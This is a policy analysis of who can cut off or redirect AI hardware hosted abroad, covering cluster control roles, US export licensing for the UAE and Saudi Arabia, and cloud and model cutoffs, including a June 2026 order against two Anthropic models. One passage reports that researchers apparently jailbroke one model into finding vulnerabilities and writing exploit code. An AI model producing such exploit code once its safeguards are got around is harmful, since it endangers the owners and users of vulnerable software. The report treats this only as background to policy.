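# Leverage and control in international AI compute deals: who can cut off or redirect hosted hardware

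## Who controls which part of a hosted AI cluster

An international AI compute deal is an agreement to install one country's AI chips in another country, often in return for investment, energy or political commitments. AI chips do many calculations in parallel, which is necessary for training and running large AI models. Most of the chips in these deals, also called GPUs, come from the US company Nvidia. A cluster is a group of thousands or hundreds of thousands of chips, connected by a fast internal network so that they can work on one job. Companies usually measure a large cluster by the electricity it draws; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor.

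The exporting state is the one whose law governs the sale and use of the chips, usually the United States, and the host state is the one where the hardware is located. Several companies are also involved. The chip maker sells the hardware, the owner holds title to it, the operator runs the data center or the cloud, and the tenant rents the computing. Any of them can carry out some form of cutoff, an act that stops a partner from using the computing. Some of them could also carry out diversion, which is moving chips, or computing time on them, to a user or purpose that the deal does not allow.

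### What a running cluster needs

An AI chip cannot compute without firmware, the low-level code that starts it and controls its circuits, and a driver, the program through which an operating system gives it work. Nvidia writes both for its own chips. Cloud management software divides the machine among tenants, schedules their jobs and keeps their data apart. A tenant that did not train its own AI model gets one from a developer such as OpenAI, either as a service over the network or as a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone with a copy run it.

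| Part | Usual supplier | Who can withdraw it | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chip maker, under an export licence | Exporting state, chip maker | No growth or replacement; installed chips keep running |
| Spare parts and repairs | Chip maker, makers of servers and network equipment | The same companies, exporting state | Capacity shrinks as components fail |
| Firmware and drivers | Chip maker | Chip maker, by choice or on a government's order | Installed versions keep working, without fixes |
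| Cloud management software | Cloud company, or the owner's own engineers | Cloud company, or its home state through an order to it | Tenants lose access if the cloud company runs the system; a locally run copy can carry on |
| AI models | Model developer | Developer, or its home state | A service over the network ends; weights already on site still run |
| Electricity | Utilities in the host state | Utility, host state | The cluster stops when backup power runs out |
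| Cooling | Building operator, local utilities | Building operator, host state | Chips slow down, then shut off to avoid damage |
| Network links | Telecom companies, cable owners | Host state, telecom companies, states where cables land | Distant tenants lose access; users on site may keep it |
| Staff | Operator, contractors, chip maker | Employers, or either state through visas and work bans | Faults pile up |
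| Legal permission | Exporting state for chips, host state for land and business | Either state | Companies that obey the law have to stop |

The host state's means of control tend to act quickly, since a cluster without power or cooling becomes useless the same day. Withholding new hardware takes much longer to have an effect. AI chips last three to five years before they need replacing, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, so a host that loses its supplier can keep using its existing chips for some of that time. The exporter can act quickly through cloud services and models that a foreign company runs over the network.

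Hosts know about the outside connections. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, called data centers "sovereign assets" at a conference that Khaleej Times covered in *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He wanted to protect substations, cable routes and subsea links, and to guard against risks from "every vendor with remote access to its systems". A vendor needs that access to maintain the machines, and a government with authority over the vendor could try to use it to cut them off.

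### The UAE framework of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, for example, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. It would be the largest such campus outside the US, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 is to build the campus, and several US companies are to help operate it. The announcement reserved the computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). The two governments also promised to work on know-your-customer rules, which require a cloud company to check who is renting its machines.

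Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is the first phase of the campus, though people often confuse the two. Its partners divided the work in May 2025: G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides network equipment and security, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the UAE president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts and mentions a matching Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the US.

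Electricity is the hardest Emirati contribution to replace. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) estimates that the first gigawatt of capacity, at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers use now. State-backed companies are building the supply, including a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers.

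The widely quoted figure of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year comes from press reports; the Commerce Department's announcement gave no number. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, one fifth would go to G42 and the rest to US companies with data centers on the campus. For comparison, the largest AI cluster in the world at that time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had about 200,000 chips. Accounts differ on how firm the number is. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called it a guaranteed import quota for G42, which would keep 20% and pass on the rest. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a preliminary agreement of uncertain duration, with 100,000 chips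 a year for G42 and 400,000 for US firms. Chavez's wording is safer, because the number of chips delivered under a yearly ceiling depends on the export licences that Washington grants.

Deliveries so far have been small compared with these numbers. On 9 May 2026, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch of chips had reached the UAE and that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In the same speech, he said the US had approved thousands of chips in November 2025 (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*). He is an interested party and gave no exact count.

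On 18 November 2026 the research group Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction with no capacity running, and projected 200 megawatts for December. The latest satellite image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* is a year old, so the figure of zero running capacity is an estimate. The 200 megawatts would power the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that one GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If the same ratio holds for the closely related GB300, 200 megawatts would power roughly 100,000 GB300s, or one year of G42's reported share. Chavez also gives 100,000 chips for the first phase, but he describes that phase as the whole gigawatt. On Epoch AI's figures, that many chips would use only a fifth of a gigawatt.

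The National wrote in October 2026 that everything beyond the first phase, the other four gigawatts, "remains on paper", and that plan is changing. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. Officials now lean towards a network of sites across the country instead of the single campus, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first phase is to go ahead with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

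### Owner, operator and tenant

According to the official Emirati page, OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE, while according to Chavez, the UAE owns and operates the facilities. Both can be right, because "operator" can mean whoever runs the building, with its power, cooling, guards and racks, or the company that runs the cloud. The cloud operator holds the administrator accounts, decides which tenant gets which chips and can close an account from another continent.

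The 2024 Microsoft–G42 partnership has the clearest division of roles. G42 owns and runs the data center, and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside it, under a September 2024 US export approval that limits access and use. G42 has also agreed to move its own applications to Azure. G42 could therefore shut Microsoft out of the building, and Microsoft could close G42's Azure accounts. At Stargate UAE, G42 pays for the campus and probably owns the chips, which OpenAI will use.

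Saudi Arabia has one deal at each end of the range from US to local control. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, has a joint "AI Zone" with Amazon Web Services in which Amazon will run the cloud. Ownership of the buildings was still undisclosed when Chavez wrote in October 2025. In a separate project, Humain is buying Nvidia chips, starting with 18,000, and expects to own and operate everything itself. The US government could act on the AI Zone through an order to Amazon, but at Humain's own sites it would have to work through the chip maker or the export licence.

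Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue for sending large shipments of chips to US companies, their subsidiaries or joint ventures, because US officials would have more tools against misuse if a US company were accountable than if a Gulf company had sole control. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, since US cloud companies see little of what their customers do with the chips.

Just Security raised the case in which G42 owns the whole cluster and US companies only have an exclusive right to rent their portions. US officials might then worry that the Emirati state would pool all the chips for a national project. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think that nationalizing and combining existing data centers "would not be straightforward", and they favour dividing chips among several companies to make it harder still. Their argument is persuasive about redirection, because an owner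 without the administrator accounts can close the site at once but has to take over or replace the management software before it can use the chips. Dividing the chips helps much less against a shutdown if all the companies draw power from the same state-backed suppliers.

### Two states with authority over one building

Companies in these deals are subject to two overlapping legal systems. International law recognizes several grounds on which a state can claim jurisdiction (legal authority), and two of them are relevant to data centers.

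Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply the nationality principle to data center operators. They call these operators jurisdictional "hooks" because a government can use its authority over a domestic company to gain legal leverage over a data center in another country.

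If Microsoft runs the cloud in a data hall in Abu Dhabi, the UAE can inspect, regulate or close the hall because it stands on Emirati soil. The US can order Microsoft to keep records or drop a customer because Microsoft is a US company. Both states have authority, so Microsoft could receive contradictory orders. Richardson and colleagues point out that which order prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states. The UAE can send police to the hall. The US can threaten the parent company with severe penalties, but this affects what happens in the hall only while Microsoft still controls the machines there.

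The US and China have both passed laws that require their companies to comply with government requests for data wherever it is stored. An order to stop serving a customer needs a different legal basis, such as sanctions or export law. Some commentators have proposed settling conflicts over jurisdiction in advance through "data embassies", which would place data in a Gulf facility under US jurisdiction. In 2025, Just Security could not establish whether US officials had taken up the idea or whether local partners would accept it.

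### How often a foreign company runs the data center

Richardson and colleagues also tried to measure how widely the nationality principle applies. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, and followed up by hand where it returned nothing clear. They checked every entry against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the US, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

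| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies run fewer than one in five projects but about half of the value, because their projects are larger. The Chinese row includes data centers inside China. Without those, Chinese companies have 6% of projects and 1% of value. The paper's statement that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value also seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. The same table supports a figure nearer 49%.

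The largest weakness in the data is that some operators are unidentified. The US share of investment value would be 84% if all of them were American and 48% if none were. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. Investment is also only a rough proxy for computing power, because land, labour and imported equipment costs vary by country and bulk buyers get discounts. China's projects are probably undercounted, since little about them is public. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Humain existed.

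The authors also estimate that the US could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing. They take the 54% that the market research firm Synergy Research Group places on US soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. This estimate deserves less confidence than the table because it combines two different kinds of measure. Synergy's figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, while the 48% is a share of investment that includes unbuilt facilities.

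The finding is still uncomfortable for host governments, because a foreign government can have legal power over the operator of a data center on their soil. US legal power over operators doesn't cover every project, however. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable US or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. The US has broader leverage through chips, since every AI project in the dataset with public information about its GPUs used US-designed ones.

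## Export licences and the power to stop the next shipment

An export licence is government permission for a particular export. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for AI chips and writes the rules on who needs one. Congress gave BIS this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the US, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users within a foreign country. If a shipment needs a licence and BIS withholds it, the supplier can't legally send the chips.

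### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled category, which includes practically every chip a company would now choose for training a large model. A lower category covers some slower chips. The rules also cover servers that contain these chips, and related software and technical knowledge.

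Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them and other companies build them into servers, so a shipment to Abu Dhabi may never enter the United States. It is still subject to US law because the foreign direct product rule extends BIS's authority to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a chip covered by this rule remains covered after it is built into a foreign-made server. BIS's authority also continues after delivery. A buyer in Abu Dhabi may need BIS's permission to pass its chips on to another company in the same city, because that is an in-country transfer.

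Whether a shipment needs a licence depends largely on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups: A:5 contains the closest US partners, D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in D:1 (a national security list), D:4 or D:5. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4. A separate requirement applies to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operate, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the BIS guidance confirming this requirement.

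### How BIS grants, delays and withdraws a licence

The exporter, usually the chip maker or a server company, applies to BIS for a licence and names the goods, the quantity, the buyer and the end users. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. Depending on the destination, BIS either starts from a presumption of denial or decides case by case. Direct sales to China and other D:5 countries face a presumption of denial, apart from a limited path for less powerful chips, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

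Under the export regulations, the US government has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. This period is paused while it seeks assurances from the host government about how the buyer will use the goods. Officials can therefore delay an application for as long as the two governments are negotiating, without refusing it. The delay is expensive for a host that has already paid for buildings and power plants.

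BIS can also approve an export with conditions on quantity, users or security. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the limited path for exports to China, requires independent testing of the chips in the US before shipment. A licence normally lasts four years, and BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it without notice.

### What a licence cannot do to installed chips

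Revoking a licence stops future deliveries. Chips already in the data hall keep running, because the licence is a legal permission with no technical link to the hardware. BIS can make them harder to maintain by blocking replacement servers, controlled software and technical help. If the owner has broken the terms, the regulations also forbid anyone who knows of the violation from servicing or using the chips. Nvidia and its US partners would have to comply. A host government that had decided to keep the cluster running would probably ignore the ban on use, but it would have to manage without repairs from companies that obey US law.

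In November 2026 BIS claimed somewhat more authority over installed hardware. Under its new remote-access rule, a data center that starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies needs BIS's authorisation, even if the chips arrived legally years before, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear, because BIS had previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access and Congress has not passed it. Even if the courts accept BIS's position, the rule creates a legal duty and a penalty but gives BIS no way to turn off a server in Abu Dhabi.

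### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration tried to set in advance how many chips each country could have. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement worldwide and added controls on the weights of closed AI models, and most of its requirements were to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could each import chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and companies that obtained a special security approval could import more.

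On 13 May 2025, two days before those duties were to begin, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled on 15 May.

The withdrawal removed the country limits and left the older licence requirement for D:4 countries in place. Gulf buyers could now ask for far more chips, but there was no published formula for how many they would get. This gave US officials more room to bargain. The withdrawal also left companies unsure which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, and that uncertainty lasted until BIS formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

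### Slow approvals in the Gulf

The May 2025 agreement with the UAE did not itself permit any exports. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's first batch did not arrive until around May 2026.

At roughly 2.5 H100s per GB300, 35,000 chips are equivalent to almost 88,000 H100s, so each company's authorisation exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for its entire country. But 35,000 GB300s are enough for only about a third of the first 200 megawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

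Press reports in the autumn of 2025 linked the wait to US demands that the UAE first settle its promised investments in America. The delay alone is weak evidence for this, because the governments also had security terms to negotiate. The Commerce Department provided better evidence when it eased the rules in July 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) said the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, including a promise to match its AI infrastructure spending at home with spending in the US. It also gave Emirati help in the war with Iran as a reason for the new status. Washington was evidently trading chip access for things that had little to do with the security of the chips.

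### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS published the new terms as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. On 10 July 2026, these terms moved the UAE out of Group D:4 and a related list for chemical and biological weapons, and into Group A:5. Exporters can use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) for countries in A:5, which lets them ship many military, space and industrial goods without an individual licence if they keep certain records.

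The change of group alone would have let every company in the UAE buy AI chips without a licence, because BIS applies the licence requirement by destination only to the D groups. BIS prevented this by keeping the requirement for the UAE by name and listing the exempt recipients. According to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, the country's upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

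| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA for other goods | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | No | None |
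| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | None |

The exemption applies only if the recipient and all end users are on the list, so G42 can't import chips on behalf of an unlisted company. BIS also kept its separate bans on particular uses and users, such as weapons programmes. But the rule doesn't limit the number of chips. In principle, G42 could buy more chips in a month than the 35,000 it was allowed in November 2025, if Nvidia had them to sell and G42 had the electricity to run them.

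A company that is not on the list can ask BIS to add it. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy take part in ordinary licence reviews but have no stated role in these decisions.

### G42's deadline

Under the published rule's preamble, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to BIS to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule's list of approved companies gives the same date, as do most law firms, but Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives 10 April. The discrepancy probably comes from the starting point. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* describes a period of 270 days from the effective date,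 10 July, which ends on 6 April. Counting from publication on 14 July gives 10 April.

BIS did not define "US company". Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that they had never seen such language and didn't know whether to take it seriously. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) describes possibilities ranging from incorporating in a US state to selling a majority stake to a US company, or putting only the sensitive parts of the business under US control with a separate board. It cites a Bloomberg report that G42 has held exploratory talks about a majority sale. G42 said only that it already has substantial US ties and will comply with the rules. BIS did not answer EnterpriseAM's questions.

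BIS could renew G42's authorisation without any change in the company's ownership. The condition that G42 become a US company appears only in the rule's preamble, where BIS explains its decision. The binding text, a short note under the list of approved companies, ends the authorisation automatically on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". G42 would therefore be wise to get written confirmation from BIS even if it moved to Delaware. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed for *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status rather than restructure the company for it.

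If G42 applies, it would need to do so by early March to be sure of an answer in time, since BIS has 30 days to decide and another five to notify the applicant. A lapse would not affect the chips G42 has already installed. It would need licences to buy more, while the eight US companies could go on importing without them. US companies would then probably buy and own more of the new chips on the Abu Dhabi campus. The deadline also gives G42 a reason to import as much as it can before April, which would weaken the threat of a lapse.

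An export licence gives Washington the most leverage while the buyer is still waiting for chips. If G42 became a US company, Washington could also give it orders under the nationality principle for as long as it owned the installed hardware, though the UAE would keep its authority over the site. This would be a major concession for Abu Dhabi, because G42 is its national AI champion and has been its main hope of becoming an AI power in its own right.

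BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), kept the UAE's special arrangement and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, with an exemption for US companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated 1 December, lists a UAE licence requirement with an exception for approved entities among the new measures, but this requirement largely carries over the July arrangement. None of the law firms' accounts of the November rule mentions a new date for G42.

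It is hard to predict who will make the April decision, and G42 may have to persuade others besides the Commerce Department. BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### Saudi Arabia still depends on licences

Saudi Arabia received no such upgrade in July, so exports there still need licences because it is a D:4 country. Humain's authorisation from November 2025 covers up to 35,000 chips, and any larger order needs a new decision. US companies need licences too. Amazon can send chips to its own UAE data centres without one, but not to the AI Zone it is building with Humain in Saudi Arabia.

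The UAE's legal position is less secure than it looks. BIS released the July rule and brought it into force on the same day, without asking for public comment, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual procedure. BIS could remove the UAE from Group A:5 just as quickly. In the November rule, it threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its controls, and listed import restrictions and bans on individual companies as further penalties.

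Saudi Arabia and the UAE differ most in what happens when US officials do nothing. If BIS never acts on Humain's next application, the Saudi company gets no more chips. If BIS does nothing about the UAE, the UAE government and the US companies can keep importing indefinitely, and G42 can do so until 6 April. To stop them, officials would have to change a published rule, and Congress and eight large US companies that benefit from the rule would see the change. A cutoff over a minor dispute is therefore much less likely in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia, where a delay can look like routine processing.

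### Whether the US gave away too much

The Commerce Department presents the July rule as fair treatment for a close military partner. The US named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS credits it with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The change also creates revenue for US technology companies, according to the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). BIS also says that the UAE has more than $1 trillion invested in the US, and that a US export control officer stationed in the UAE works with local authorities to prevent diversion.

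Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its risks to national security. Part of the controversy concerns the fund MGX, which had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It made the investment using a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a steady value, issued by a company linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). This is a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that the investment influenced the rule. MGX also received a weaker benefit than G42, since it still needs licences.

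The critics' argument about control is stronger than the one about motive. Under the old system, BIS could review each large order before the chips left the factory. The July rule lets listed recipients import any quantity, and US officials may learn of a problem only after the chips are running, when a licence is least useful. The exemption for Emirati government agencies is the most generous part of the rule because it includes the armed forces and has no expiry date.

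The investment the US receives in return is harder to measure. Neither the rule nor BIS's press release gives an amount or schedule for the matching investments, and no clause in the rule would end the exemptions if the money failed to arrive. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42, an Emirati company, secured $550 million in financing in June 2026, is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts, and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Together these sites would have 80 megawatts, less than half of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. Other Emirati investments, such as MGX's stakes in US AI companies, might also count.

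Commerce can argue that it kept leverage over G42, the most important recipient. G42 will need new chips for years as the campus grows, and BIS can let G42's status lapse in April without writing a new rule. BIS set no expiry date for the government agencies and the US companies, so it would have to revoke their access.

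## Cutting off cloud services and AI models

Revoking an export licence leaves installed chips running, but the tenants who rent them can still lose access. Most tenants log in to a cloud account, request machines through the cloud provider's software, and often send their work to an AI model that a developer in another country controls. Companies can withdraw access to all of these over the network, even when the data centre has full power and every chip works.

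### How a working cluster becomes useless

The simplest way for a cloud company to cut off a customer is to disable its account. The cloud system checks who is making each request before carrying it out, so it then rejects all of that customer's requests. The customer also loses its stored data unless it has a copy elsewhere. Other tenants in the same building may not notice the cutoff.

Withdrawing the cloud management software affects every tenant. The software schedules jobs and renews the digital credentials that machines need to accept each other's instructions. Without it, tenants can't start new jobs. Jobs already running may continue for a while, but the machines stop working together as their credentials expire. If the owner still has physical access, it can install other software, but rebuilding a large cloud would probably take months.

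Halting firmware and driver updates does damage much more slowly. Newly discovered security holes stay open, and future AI models may need features that the old drivers lack.

A developer that sells access to its AI model as a service can cut off customers quickly. Customers send their requests with a digital key, and the developer can cancel one customer's key or take the model offline for everyone. A customer that built its products around that model then has to adapt them to another model, even if its own chips still work.

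### Government orders and company decisions

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes two main ways the US government can order a cutoff. Under sanctions law, the Treasury can bar US companies from doing business with a named person or organisation. Under export control law, the Commerce Department can bar supply to a country, for a type of use, or to a category of people, such as those of a particular nationality. Sanctions therefore usually affect one named customer, while an export control can affect many customers whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. In both cases, the provider has to comply even if its contract promises uninterrupted service.

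A company can also choose to end service because it thinks a customer has broken its terms or become too risky to serve. It can do this within minutes, without a legal finding. But it loses revenue, alarms its other customers and may face a lawsuit for breach of contract. Such a lawsuit is much less useful to a customer whose provider acted on a government order. That customer has to persuade the government to reverse the order or challenge it in court.

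Some cutoffs fall between these two types. In June 2026 OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government had not issued a formal order.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

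The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes this passage and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement included "deemed exports", meaning transfers of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, which count as exports to their home countries. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to transfer either model even to a Canadian engineer on its own staff in San Francisco.

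Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening, including US citizens. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A network address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Many customers also had staff of several nationalities, or built Anthropic's models into products for users Anthropic never dealt with.

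#### The government's reasons and legal authority

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company believed the government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

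Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order took nothing important away from a Chinese intelligence service. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the administration gave a different account. Officials said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

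The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as S&P Global (2026) reported. This letter had no interagency review. That helps explain how the government could act three days after the models' release, when an ordinary licence application can take months.

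The letter's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries. Neither had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreigner. The letter also treated using a model over the network as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises a similar doubt about deemed exports, which require the "release" of a technology. Someone who types questions into Fable 5 sees its answers but learns little about how it works.

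#### Who lost access

Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost it without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The EU had been offered Mythos 5 in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models, was reportedly cut off too, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* on the policy blog consensusdrift.

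The ban also hurt US customers. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from the people who find and fix security flaws (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

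The immediate damage was smaller than one would expect from these numbers. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Cisco and the security company Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model. A similar order would do far more harm if it covered all of a developer's models, or a model that hospitals and ministries had used for years.

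#### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides negotiated for two weeks. The government then lifted the restrictions in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff; Fable 5 stays off |
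| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

The organisations on the June 26 list were all American, according to Chatham House. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later, he announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining diversion risk (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

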